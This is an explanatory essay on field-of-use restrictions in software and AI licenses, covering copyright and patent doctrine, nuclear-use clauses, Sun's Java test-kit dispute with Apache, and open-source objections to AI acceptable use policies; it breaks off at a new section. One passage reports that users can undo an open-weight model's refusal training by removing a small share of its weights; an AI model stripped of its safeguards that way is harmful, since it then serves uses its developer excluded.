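# Use restrictions in software licenses and what they predict for AI

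## What a use restriction in a license is and how it works

A use restriction is a term in a software license that withholds permission to use the program for certain purposes. Lawyers also call it a field-of-use restriction. Software vendors have written such terms for decades, for instance to keep their products out of nuclear plants. More recently, some programmers have added clauses against violating human rights, and AI companies attach lists of forbidden uses, such as harassment and disinformation, to the models they release. The open-source movement, which publishes code that anyone may use for any purpose, refuses to call a license with such a clause open source, while the ethical-source movement holds that programmers should be able to refuse uses they think are wrong. Some legal scholars would prefer that legislatures set the limits.

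### Why software needs a license

Code is copyrighted as soon as somebody writes it. Without a license, nobody but the author may reproduce the code, distribute it or build new work on it, according to *Choosing the right license*, a guide for programmers from the code-sharing site GitHub. A license is the author's permission to do some or all of those things. Someone who publishes code in a public GitHub repository agrees only that other users may view it and "fork" it (make their own copy on the site), as *No License* explains.

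Reading a printed book requires no license because it makes no copy, but running a program copies it into the computer's working memory. Both sides accepted this in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The case concerned software that played the online game World of Warcraft on a player's behalf. Under an exception in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, the owner of a copy of a program may make another if that is "an essential step" in using the program with a machine.

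The exception protects only owners, which is one reason vendors insist that they license software rather than sell it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the same appeals court treated a design-software company's customers as licensees. It considered whether the company said it was granting a license, significantly restricted transfer of the software, and imposed notable restrictions on use. This test is somewhat circular, because restrictions in the agreement help make the customer a licensee, and a licensee needs the agreement's permission to run the program. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2017), summarizing a US Copyright Office study of software in consumer products, noted that a person can own a device but be only a licensee of the software inside it, and that some courts have refused to enforce such license agreements.

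Copyright is a bundle of separate rights, including the rights to copy, adapt and distribute a work. An owner can grant some of these rights and keep others, or grant all of them subject to terms. A license can therefore allow everyone to copy a program, change it and give it away, but still forbid them to use it for a particular purpose. What the owner can do about a violation is harder to determine and depends on four legal ideas.

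### Condition, covenant, privity and pass-through

Suppose Ana writes a program that counts vehicles in footage from traffic cameras. She puts it online for anyone to copy, under a license whose only restriction is that nobody may use the program to track individual drivers. Ben downloads it, accepts the license, and uses the program to track drivers.

If Ana's restriction is a covenant, Ben has broken a promise, and Ana can sue him for breach of contract. But contract damages generally cover only the loss that the breach caused. Because Ana gave the program away, her loss may be close to nothing.

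If the restriction is a condition, Ben has permission to copy only if he keeps to it. Once he tracks drivers, he is copying without a license, and Ana can sue for copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit's list of remedies for infringement includes the infringer's profits or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, court orders to stop, seizure of infringing copies, and costs and attorneys' fees.

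Even if Ana writes "on condition that" into her license, violating the condition may not infringe her copyright. The Ninth Circuit also requires that the violation involve something copyright reserves to the owner. It borrowed another court's example of a license to make one copy of a book on condition that the licensee not read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches the contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. Ben's tracking looks much like reading those pages, so it is probably only a breach of contract too.

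Suppose Ben then gives a copy of the program to Cara, who has never seen Ana's license. Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so Ana has no contract claim against Cara, whatever Cara does with the cameras. Copyright, however, holds against everyone. If Ana never gave Cara permission to copy the program, Ana may have an infringement claim against her even though they have never dealt with each other.

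To guard against this, Ana could have added a pass-through clause, which requires anyone who passes on the program, or something built from it, to impose the same restriction on the recipient. Blizzard's license for World of Warcraft had a simple version, which let a player transfer the game only to someone who accepted the license. The clause works as long as each person in the chain complies. If Ben leaves it out when he gives Cara her copy, he breaks his promise to Ana, but Cara still hasn't agreed to the restriction.

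### Five kinds of clause

Use restrictions differ a good deal in what they are for, and most fall into one of five kinds.

- Disclaimers of suitability warn that the maker did not design the program for some dangerous setting. Sun Microsystems, which created the Java programming language, had licensees acknowledge that certain software was not designed or intended for use in a nuclear facility.
- Market limits confine a product to one group of customers. Blizzard allowed its game "only for non-commercial entertainment purposes", in the court's summary, and kept it out of cyber cafes that had not obtained permission.
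- Bans on harmful conduct, or behavioral-use clauses, name an act and not an industry. The license for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, rules out uses that would "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote this among many similar terms.
- Bans on named users withhold the license from particular organizations. In 2018 a maintainer of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, briefly added a list of companies that could not use it because they worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.
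- Bans on competing stop customers from using a product to build a rival one. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 told users not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

These kinds of restriction overlap. A disclaimer may only warn users, to protect the vendor if something goes wrong, or it may also withhold permission. A rule against commercial use is a market limit, but as Henderson and Lemley observe, it also shuts out competitors, whatever they would be willing to pay. The kinds also differ in how easily anyone can tell that a user has broken them. Whether a company is on a list is a matter of fact, but deciding whether a picture disparages somebody takes judgment, and a license usually doesn't say who decides.

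AI companies tend to put their bans on harmful conduct in a separate document, an acceptable use policy, which the main agreement incorporates by reference. Henderson and Lemley compared several of these policies and found that they ban much the same things: illegal activity, abuse, invasion of privacy, sexually explicit material, impersonation, and professional advice in fields like medicine and law without review by a qualified person.

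### The origin in patent licensing

Patent owners have long restricted licensees to one field. The leading American case is *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered patented amplifiers that were useful both in theaters and at home. The companies that pooled the patents gave Western Electric and Electrical Research Products exclusive licenses for the commercial field, which included sound equipment for films, and licensed about fifty manufacturers to serve the home market. One of these manufacturers, American Transformer Company, could sell amplifiers only for amateur, experimental and broadcast radio reception. It sold some to General Talking Pictures for use in theaters, and both companies knew that the license did not allow it.

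Justice Brandeis, writing for the majority, held that both companies had infringed. He reasoned that a patent owner may limit a licensee to one field, and that a sale outside that field has the same effect as a sale with no license at all. A buyer who knows the facts is in no better position than if it had built the amplifiers without permission. Justice Black dissented, joined by Justice Reed. The amplifiers were of a standard type that worked in many fields, and the buyer now owned them. Black argued that if the buyer had changed its plans after the purchase and kept the amplifiers out of theaters, the two companies' state of mind on the day of the sale could hardly have made the companies infringers.

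The majority left open whether a patent owner can use patent law to enforce a restriction on someone who buys a patented article in the ordinary way. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it cannot in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20 percent off to customers who signed a contract to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies acquired the empties, refilled them and sold them. Lexmark sued those companies for patent infringement and lost. Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, an owner who sells an article gives up all patent rights in it, however clearly the contract restricts its use. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts with its own customers, but the refillers had not signed any.

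The Court did not apply this rule to licenses because a patent owner who grants one is "exchanging rights, not goods", and may grant as few rights as it likes. The legal scholar Mann, in *Federal Circuit loses again*, points out a limit on that freedom: when a licensee makes a sale that its license permits, the sale exhausts the patent just as the owner's own sale would. The 1938 rule therefore still applies, but fairly narrowly. It covers a manufacturer that sells outside its licensed field and a buyer who knows it is doing so, but not a household that buys an amplifier honestly and later uses it in a theater.

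Under a similar rule in copyright, the first-sale doctrine, a copyright owner who sells a copy of a work cannot stop the buyer from reselling that copy. But unlike someone who gives away a used cartridge, a person who gives away a program usually keeps it and makes a new copy, which no earlier sale covers. The rule may also not apply when a vendor only licenses its software. In *Vernor v. Autodesk*, a man who resold copies of Autodesk's program could not rely on first sale, because the customers he got them from had never owned them.

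So the owner of a program can keep control over copies long after a cartridge maker has lost control over its cartridges. But the software owner has less power than the patent owner to restrict what people use a product for. The Patent Act reserves the *use* of an invention to the patent owner, so using a patented amplifier for an unlicensed purpose is itself an infringement. Copyright law reserves copying, adapting and distributing to the copyright owner, but gives no general right over what people do with a copy they lawfully have. A copyright owner who puts a use restriction in a license is therefore trying to control use through rights over other acts, which causes much of the legal uncertainty about these clauses.

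### Code, weights and hosted models

Ana's program is code, which is text that a person wrote, and copyright plainly covers it. AI licenses apply the same kind of clause to two other things, which behave differently.

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which Henderson and Lemley describe as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces the numbers, and separate software runs the calculations. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect weights at all, in which case the developer would have no copyright permission to withdraw.

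Other developers keep the weights to themselves and host the model. Users type into a web page, or connect their own programs to the provider's servers, and receive only the answers. The provider can then enforce its terms without going to court, by closing an account. OpenAI did so in January 2024, after a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, used its model to build a chatbot that imitated him. But to enforce its terms this way, the provider has to know what its customers are doing, which may require reading confidential material.

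The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce a use restriction by closing a user's account. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which removing three percent of a model's weights was enough to do so. After release, the developer can only watch for misuse and sue.

Hosting does not solve everything either, because customers can post the model's answers online. A stranger who finds them there, and who might train a competing model on them, has not agreed to any terms, just like Cara.

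### What is in dispute

Vendors, programmers, AI companies and lawyers disagree about several things that determine whether Ana's clause is worth writing. They disagree about whether a court would enforce it against Ben, and whether the answer changes when Ana licenses weights instead of code. They also disagree about whether a company that likes the program would accept the clause or look for another program without one. It is also uncertain whether the restriction would remain once Cara had built the program into her own product, and whether Ben would have done anything differently if he had read the clause carefully. Evidence can help with all of these questions. It helps less with their disagreement about whether Ana or the legislature should decide what other people do with traffic cameras.

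## Nuclear exclusions and other limits set by software vendors

Software vendors restrict use mostly for commercial reasons, one of which is risk. A company that writes a general-purpose program tests it for ordinary jobs and prices it on the assumption that a customer will lose some time or data if it fails. In a reactor's control system, the same failure might cost more than the company has ever earned. The company could test the program to the standard a reactor needs and insure itself, but its other customers would then be paying for work that does nothing for them. It may be more sensible to leave the reactor to a specialist supplier. The argument is stronger when the program is free, because the vendor has no revenue to offset even a small chance of an enormous claim. Baker (2003) wrote on a mailing list for Debian, a free operating system, that Sun probably included its nuclear clause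 to avoid the lawsuits that would follow a critical failure.

The other reason vendors limit use is to charge in some markets and not others. A vendor may want to make a program free on desktop computers, for example, but not for companies that build it into machines. If it had to offer everyone the same terms, it might well charge everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this kind of arrangement for patented amplifiers in 1938. In the vendor's view, customers lose nothing they had a right to, since they can turn down the offer and buy something else, though this assumes that an alternative exists.

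### The wording of nuclear clauses

Sun Microsystems gave away an early version of Java but banned certain uses outright. Its *Java Developer's Kit Version 1.0.2 Binary Code License* (1996) describes the software as not designed or intended for controlling aircraft or air traffic, or for designing, building, running or maintaining a nuclear facility. The licensee "warrants that it will not use or redistribute the Software for such purposes".

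Sun Microsystems later softened this restriction. Under its *Binary Code License Agreement* for a later version of Java, users acknowledge that the software is not designed or intended for nuclear facilities, but they no longer promise to keep it out of them. Sun also disclaims any warranty that the software is fit for such use.

Apple's *Software License Agreement for iTunes for Windows* contains both a warning and a promise. Users acknowledge that the music player is unsuitable wherever a failure could lead to death, injury or severe damage, including in nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support and weapons systems. This acknowledgment warns users about such uses but doesn't prohibit them. In the section on export control, users promise not to use iTunes for any purpose that US law prohibits, including making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The promise adds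 little to the law, because it covers only what the law already forbids.

Other vendors ban high-risk uses that are legal. The software company Embarcadero, in a clause listed in the contract database Law Insider, tells customers they "may not use or allow others to use" its product in nuclear plants, air traffic control, life support and similar systems. The clause also makes the customer solely responsible for any resulting loss.

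The most disputed version is one that Sun added to the BSD license, a short open-source license that otherwise lets people do almost anything with the code. Users acknowledge that the software is "not designed, licensed or intended" for use in a nuclear facility. The word "licensed" matters in SPDX, a catalog of standard license names and texts, whose entry for the *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License* distinguishes this text from an otherwise identical one that only disclaims such use. The *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License 2014*, also in SPDX, has the same sentence under the name of Oracle, which had bought Sun. SPDX's *BSD 3-Clause No Military License* replaces the nuclear facility with a military one.

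If "licensed" means permitted by Sun, then Sun is withholding permission. But Weber (2007), in *Licensing issues (Java/OpenGL-based graphics package for octave)*, thought Sun meant licensed by the US Department of Energy, in which case the sentence means only that no regulator has approved the software. Baker suspected the word was left over from Sun's standard text for commercial products. Hrončok (2021) asked developers of Fedora, another free operating system, about a file with this clause. One thought Sun had worded it carefully to avoid restricting use, and another read it as a ban. Hrončok agreed to remove the file.

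The wordings compare as follows.

| License | Key words | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| MIT license, "Nuclear Variant", quoted in the thread Hrončok started | "not designed or intended for use or resale" | Disclaim fitness |
| Sun Microsystems, later Java license | "You acknowledge", "not designed or intended" | Ask for an acknowledgement and disclaim fitness |
| Apple, on nuclear facilities | "acknowledge", "not intended or suitable" | Ask for an acknowledgement |
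| BSD No Nuclear License, in SPDX | "You acknowledge", "not designed, licensed or intended" | Ask for an acknowledgement, and perhaps forbid |
| Sun Microsystems, 1996 Java license | "warrants that it will not use" | Forbid |
| Embarcadero, in Law Insider | "may not use or allow others to use" | Forbid |
| Apple, on weapons | "will not use" | Forbid what US law already prohibits |

Sun's texts do not define "operation" of a nuclear facility, which leaves the scope of the ban unclear. In the exchange that Weber joined, another programmer, John Eaton, asked whether the word covered only running dangerous equipment such as the reactor, or also running auxiliary systems that gather data.

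### What each wording would do after an accident

Suppose a power company uses a program to monitor pumps at a nuclear plant. The program fails to report that a pump is overheating, and the resulting accident damages the plant and injures people who live nearby. The power company accepted the program's license, but the neighbors have never seen it.

A disclaimer of fitness helps the vendor if the power company sues. Without one, the company might argue that the vendor had implicitly promised a program suited to the job. That argument is hard to make when the license warns against using the program for that job. US courts uphold disclaimers. Internet Cases' *Disclaimer in software license agreement protected vendor from liability* describes a man who blamed his tax software after a federal court barred him from preparing other people's returns. The disclaimer in the license protected the software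 company.

English law gives vendors less certainty. Out-Law's *Software company's liability clause was not 'reasonable', says High Court* reports that a London hotel had problems with its new management software almost immediately, and that the court refused to enforce a term barring customers from suing over poor performance. The court also thought the vendor should have told the hotel about problems with the product. A nuclear disclaimer might meet that standard better, since it states the danger in advance.

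A power company that has acknowledged that the program is unsuitable for its nuclear plant can hardly claim later that it thought otherwise, and the vendor can argue that the company knowingly took the risk. But the company hasn't promised not to use the program at the plant, so the vendor has no claim against it for doing so.

A ban gives the vendor its own claim against the customer. Under Sun's 1996 wording, the power company would breach the license as soon as it used the program on the pumps, and the license would end immediately, without notice. Continued use might then also infringe copyright, but that is less certain, for the reasons that made Ana's position against Ben difficult. The breach of contract might matter more, because if the neighbors sued the vendor and won, the vendor could try to recover the money from the power company by arguing that the breach caused the loss.

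None of these clauses binds a reactor's neighbors, who would sue in tort, the law covering injuries outside any contract. *Software Product Liability* (1990) explains that makers of products may be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) but providers of services are not, and that courts have used various approaches to decide which a software supplier is. The vendor could cite its clause as evidence that it never expected anyone to run the program in a reactor, but a court would not have to accept that as a defense.

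In the United States, a separate system of insurance and indemnity, set out in federal regulations (eCFR), pays for injuries from radioactive material. It can protect a supplier as well as the plant's operator, but it does not cover damage to the operator's own property at the site. So at an American plant, the software license would matter mainly in a dispute between the operator and the vendor over damage to the plant itself.

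### The Java compatibility tests

Sun also used a field-of-use restriction to protect a market, and here the restriction had a visible effect.

Java is both a programming language and a standard for the software that runs programs written in it. The Java Community Process, a body that Sun created, allowed others to write their own versions of that software. Developers whose version passed the official tests could claim it was compatible with Java, and they received rights to patents that anyone following the standard would unavoidably infringe. In May 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that publishes open-source software, began writing such a version, called Harmony, and in August 2006 it asked Sun for the test kit.

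Sun offered the kit for free, but its terms limited how people could use a tested copy of Harmony. The Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* gives the example of an ordinary Dell desktop. People could run Harmony on it freely unless the computer was inside an enclosed cabinet, as in a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. Apache could not accept these terms and still publish Harmony as open source.

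Magnusson (2007), writing for Apache in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, objected that the terms protected part of Sun's commercial Java business at the expense of Apache's software. He also argued that they broke the rules of the Java Community Process. Sun had signed those rules, which bar the owner of a standard from imposing contract terms that limit independent versions. He gave Sun 30 days to offer an acceptable license or explain publicly why it could not.

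Apache could have released Harmony untested, because it owned the code. But it could not then have called Harmony compatible, and users could not have been sure they had the patent rights they needed. *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK* (2010) points out an exception for versions based largely on OpenJDK, Sun's open-source release of Java. Harmony did not qualify because its developers had written it independently.

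Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and kept the restriction, although as a member of the Java Community Process's executive committee it had earlier voted for two resolutions against such terms. That December the committee voted 12 to 3 to approve the next version of Java, whose test license had a similar restriction. Apache, Google and an individual member, Tim Peierls, voted against. *Java SE 7/8 passed* (Colebourne, 2010) reproduces the members' comments, in which several who voted yes, including Red Hat and the Eclipse Foundation, complained about the license.

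According to SAP, which also voted yes, Oracle told the committee its reason was that it could no longer enforce compatibility once people shared the code under a permissive open-source license. This reason has some merit, because anyone may alter such code after it has passed the tests. Apache answered that people who altered Harmony would have to test their own version before calling it compatible. Oracle's reason also doesn't explain why the cabinet matters. A program is just as compatible with Java in a kiosk as on a desk, but a vendor that sells licenses for devices has good reason to care about the difference.

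The Apache Software Foundation left the committee the same month. In *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee*, it concluded that Java's specifications were proprietary technology, available on whatever terms their owner chose.

Board minutes of the Apache Software Foundation show that by December 2008 Harmony had more than 99 percent of the programming interfaces required by the Java 5 standard and was ready for the tests. In October 2010 the project reported Oracle's final refusal and IBM's announcement that it would move its open-source Java work to OpenJDK. IBM employed about half of Harmony's management committee and half of its recently active programmers. By March 2011 work on the code had almost stopped, and on November 16, 2011 the board closed the project for inactivity.

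IBM's departure makes it hard to say how much of the slowdown the restriction caused. But the minutes from after the refusal attribute it partly to the license, because most developers had joined to build a certified version of Java and no longer expected to. One developer saw no point in releasing an uncertified version, because nobody with more to lose than Apache would risk using it. So the restriction kept a competitor out of the market without Sun or Oracle having to sue Apache, because they controlled the tests and the patent rights that came with passing, and could withhold both.

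### The missing nuclear cases

Vendors seem not to have enforced their nuclear clauses. There is no well-known case in which a vendor sued a customer, or ended its license, for running software in a nuclear plant.

The lack of cases could have several explanations. A vendor raises a disclaimer only when somebody sues, which normally takes an accident. Plant operators may have respected the bans or negotiated separate terms. They may also have broken the bans without the vendor finding out, and a vendor that did find out would have had little reason to sue a customer whose plant was running safely. The lack of cases therefore doesn't show that a court would refuse to enforce a ban, or that bans have kept any software out of a reactor.

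Callaway, of the Fedora project, recalled that Sun and Oracle had both been willing to reissue works without their nuclear clause. Wielaard (2017) found that the clause had disappeared from the sample programs that Oracle distributed with Java, over three years after an Oracle employee had filed a request about it. Oracle gave up little, because the sample programs were unlikely to be used in a reactor and the usual disclaimer of all warranties stayed in place. Still, a company that saw the clause as a way to keep its code out of nuclear plants would probably have resisted more. The clause looks more like extra protection against lawsuits, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a licensor really wants to prevent a use.

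### High-risk settings in AI terms

AI companies now exclude some of the same settings. Meta, like Sun in 1996, imposed a ban. Under its 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, users agree not to use the model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including those in nuclear industries and the operation of critical infrastructure.

Like Apple's, OpenAI's terms of use from the same year have more than one function. Users accept that they rely on the model's output at their own risk and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, which is mostly an acknowledgement. The terms also ban using output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including medical ones.

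Henderson and Lemley found that several policies forbid giving medical or legal advice without review by a qualified person. This rule fits less neatly, because it allows the use if a professional checks the answer. A company might want the check because it prevents mistakes, or because it makes a doctor or lawyer responsible for the mistakes that remain, and the wording is consistent with both. If a hospital ignored the rule and a patient was harmed, the developer could argue that the hospital had broken the agreement, though the patient, like the plant's neighbors, would never have agreed to its terms.

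## The open-source case against restricting use

An open-source license may not restrict what people use a program for, whether in a nuclear plant or a shopping-mall kiosk. It may warn that the program is unsuitable for a reactor, but it may not forbid anyone to run it there. Free-software and open-source programmers settled on this rule in the 1990s, and they apply it to moral restrictions as strictly as to commercial ones.

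### The rule and its origins

The Free Software Foundation, a charity founded by the programmer Richard Stallman, calls software free only if users may run it, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on changed versions. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines the first of these, freedom 0, as the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms, numbered from 1. The GNU Project later added the freedom to run a program, and numbered it 0 because it considered this freedom more basic than the others.

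The volunteers who make the Debian operating system adopted a similar rule in July 1997. It was part of guidelines that their project leader, Bruce Perens, had drafted and the other developers had revised by email. Under point 6, a license may not "restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", and the guidelines give business and genetic research as examples. Debian published the guidelines with a "social contract" that suggests a practical reason for the rule. In it, Debian promised users a system that would work in many settings, and promised other distributors that they could build on Debian without legal restrictions getting in the way.

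The *Debian Social Contract* (1997) credits Perens as its drafter. He later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition, leaving point 6 unchanged. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has used that definition since 1998 to decide which licenses count as open source.

Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, defended the ban on discrimination by citing the University of California, Berkeley, which had barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. Perens thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the restriction outlasted apartheid, and anyone who built on the program still had to include it. He also wanted software to be equally available to abortion clinics and anti-abortion groups, because he thought arguments over abortion "belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses".

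The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives a more commercial reason for point 6, which is that the movement wanted businesses to join and feared license terms that would keep them out. This is a good reason to reject Sun's rule about kiosks, but a weaker one to reject a ban on torture, because such a ban would deter very few businesses. The case against moral restrictions needs other arguments, most of which appear in Stallman's 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*.

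### What happens when restrictions add up

An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. Stallman argues that if each author could forbid some use, people would have to check the licenses of the programs they run and of everything those programs call on. He imagines one program licensed for processing any vegetable except spinach and another licensed for processing only spinach. A product may be used only for purposes that all its components allow, so a product containing both programs could not be used to process anything.

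More ordinary restrictions cause trouble too. Suppose a company sells software for planning road traffic. It includes Ana's vehicle counter, which nobody may use to track individual drivers, and a mapping library whose license forbids military use. It also includes a charting library whose license forbids causing pain to animals with a spinal column, a term the animal-rights group PETA once proposed. The software writes its daily reports with Llama 3.1, whose policy restricts using the model to operate critical infrastructure. Four customers want to buy the software.

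| Customer | Component in question | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Police looking for a stolen car | Vehicle counter | Is following a car the same as tracking its driver? |
| Army base scheduling food deliveries | Mapping library | Is delivering food a military use? |
| Slaughterhouse scheduling cattle trucks | Charting library | Does planning the route help cause pain? |
| City timing its traffic lights | Llama 3.1 | Are traffic lights critical infrastructure? |

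Each license raises a problem for only one customer, but together they put all four sales in doubt. The company may also have to pass all the restrictions on to its customers and review them whenever it replaces a component. It may have to review them even when it has replaced nothing, because some AI licenses link to acceptable use policies on other pages, which can change over time (Toscano 2025, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*).

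The problem would be smaller if authors shared one list of restrictions, because the company could then read it once. This may be starting to happen. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, compares the RAIL family of AI licenses to the early history of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which replaced separate licenses for individual programs. But a shared list requires authors to agree on what to forbid. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and is not a pacifist, so he would reject two of the restrictions in the example. A shared list might work for uses nearly everyone condemns, but those are also the uses the law is most likely to forbid already.

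### Why the GPL rules them out

Even a shared list of use restrictions would conflict with the GPL, the Free Software Foundation's own license. The GPL is a "copyleft" license, which means that people who distribute a modified version of the program must pass on the same freedoms they received.

Suppose the traffic company merges Ana's counter with somebody else's GPL-licensed code into a single program. The GPL requires the company to distribute the whole program under the GPL and, in a passage quoted in *Misunderstanding GPL's terms and conditions as restrictions*, forbids it to "impose any further restrictions" on the recipients' rights. If Ana's license has a pass-through clause, the company must forbid recipients to track drivers. It cannot obey both licenses, so it cannot distribute the program unless one of the owners makes an exception.

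The conflict arises only when the company distributes the merged program, so the company could still run it in its own offices. It could also ship the two programs separately on one disk, because the GPL covers only code that forms a single work with the GPL-licensed part. Terms other than use restrictions cause the same conflict. As the Free Software Foundation explained while drafting version 3 of the GPL, the other common free licenses also contain requirements that the GPL lacks. Version 3 accepts a short list of these, which does not include bans on particular uses.

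It is less clear what happens when the owner of a program adds restrictions to the GPL. The software project ccBT combines GPL version 2 with a RAIL license that forbids uses such as military applications and disinformation. The GPL lets recipients distribute the program, but the RAIL license does not. Version 3 of the GPL is meant to prevent such contradictions by letting recipients remove added restrictions. But the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* describes a court decision about the database company Neo4j, which had used a modified version of the AGPL, a close relative of the GPL. The court read the ban on further restrictions as binding only people who receive the software, which left the owner free to add some. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft licenses, called this reading wrong.

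### Vague terms and outdated ones

Most of the questions in the table have no obvious answer, and a careful company would have to pay a lawyer for a best guess. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, calls the use restrictions in AI licenses "difficult to interpret" even when well intended. The JSON license, which requires users to do good and not evil, is an extreme case. But the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* points out that even a requirement to obey the law causes problems, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

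Careful wording may not be enough to keep a restriction both clear and up to date. Berkeley's restriction was clear because it applied only to the South African police, but it went out of date because it was so narrow. A broader ban on helping oppressive governments would have aged better, but users would have had to decide which governments it meant. Authors can avoid choosing between a narrow and a broad restriction by keeping the power to update the terms, though users then can't be sure what they have agreed to.

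Statutes also contain vague words, but courts work out what they mean over many cases, and they rarely do this for license terms. Mitchell wonders whether the people who wrote one RAIL license mainly wanted to express ethical concern and cared less about pursuing people who misused their models. If so, precision would matter less to them, but companies that take licenses seriously would still have to work out what the terms meant.

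### Whether wrongdoers would care

Stallman thinks restrictions would fail against the people they are aimed at. A term against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. To enforce a term against torture, a developer would often have to sue in the courts of the state that the torturers work for. Stallman notes that US courts have dismissed torture victims' suits on national security grounds, and he expects them to dismiss a developer's suit too.

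This leaves out the many companies that do lawful things the author objects to. Such a company may have a legal department that reads licenses, and may want to avoid being sued. Stallman doubts that copyright law would support restrictions on lawful activities, and the example of the reader who stops before the last pages of the book shows why. But he also predicts that restrictions would drive most users to proprietary software. If users would switch software to avoid a restriction, they must take it seriously, and some of them might give up the forbidden use instead.

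The two claims fit together better if they concern different people. Cautious users may avoid a restricted program even for harmless purposes, while determined wrongdoers use it anyway. A restriction would then drive away many good users and stop few bad ones. This is plausible, but it depends on how many users fall between those two groups, and Stallman offers no evidence about that.

### Who should decide

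Stallman's last argument would apply even if restrictions worked perfectly. He compares a program to a pen. Somebody may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but pen makers should not have power over what people write. Developers can still decline to build features that mainly serve a purpose they dislike. The GNU Project accepts a program that refuses certain inputs, because users are free to change it. By the same reasoning, a developer could train an AI model to refuse harmful requests and still call it free, as long as users may undo the training.

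The Free Software Foundation does not think programmers have a right to choose any license they like. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* calls that choice a form of power, which it defines as making decisions that "affect others more than you". But by that definition, a police force that uses software to track drivers is also exercising power, and freedom 0 protects that use. Stallman can answer that the law should restrain the police, and that a programmer has no special authority to do so. That answer is reasonable where the law does restrain them, but where it doesn't, the programmer may be the only person in a position to object.

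Critics also accuse the foundation of inconsistency, arguing that copyleft imposes its author's values too. Several readers said so in the comments on Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* (2026). The GNU Project replies that copyleft only stops people from taking away the freedoms of others. That is still a value, and not every programmer shares it. But copyleft is easier to accept than a use restriction in one respect, because it places the same conditions on a hospital and a slaughterhouse, and neither has to justify its purpose.

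Others object that staying neutral is itself a moral choice. *What's wrong with ethical software licensing?* compares freedom 0 to free speech that protects harassment and hateful propaganda, and warns that free software could get the same reputation. The movement has never really claimed to be neutral about everything. It campaigns for users' control over software and, in the Open Source Initiative's case, for commercial adoption. It is neutral only about what users do with the software. Perens admitted that some people found this neutrality "extremely offensive".

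### The rule applied to AI models

When Meta described its Llama 2 model as open source in 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected to its acceptable use policy and its limits on some commercial users. The Initiative argued that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well, citing the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which now runs in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy restricted work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, though some of that work might be highly beneficial. The Initiative did not dispute that Meta could limit competitors' use of Llama, and only wanted it to stop using the term "open source". The Free Software Foundation goes further and considers all nonfree software unethical.

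In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition, which requires that anyone may use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". This also applies to weights released on their own. The definition also requires developers to publish their training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require a license for weights, since they may be free without one. An early draft left ethical and responsible use out of scope, as a separate conversation that could include government regulation.

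The Software Freedom Conservancy complained that the Initiative had compromised so that existing systems could qualify as open source AI, but few seem to. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified. Use restrictions are only part of the reason, because many developers also keep their training data private.

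Both organizations have kept to the rule since. In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation concluded that the license for Llama 3.1 was not free. The Open Source Initiative agreed in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and objected that newer versions also excluded people in the European Union. The Initiative does not seem to have mentioned RAIL licenses by name in a statement, but its definitions plainly exclude them.

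In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, it objected that the licenses don't require developers to release training data or source code, so users still can't control the software. This criticism is fair, but it has little to do with use restrictions. The foundation would reject a license that forbids surveillance even if the developer released everything. It would rather reduce injustice through public support for free software and stronger enforcement of copyleft. These measures might give people better programs, but they would not stop a police force from using one of those programs to predict crimes.

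## The ethical-source case for restricting use

Programmers in the ethical-source movement think a developer who gives software away is still partly responsible for what people do with it. They publish their source code, as open-source developers do, but their licenses withhold permission from people who would use it to do serious harm.

### The argument from responsibility

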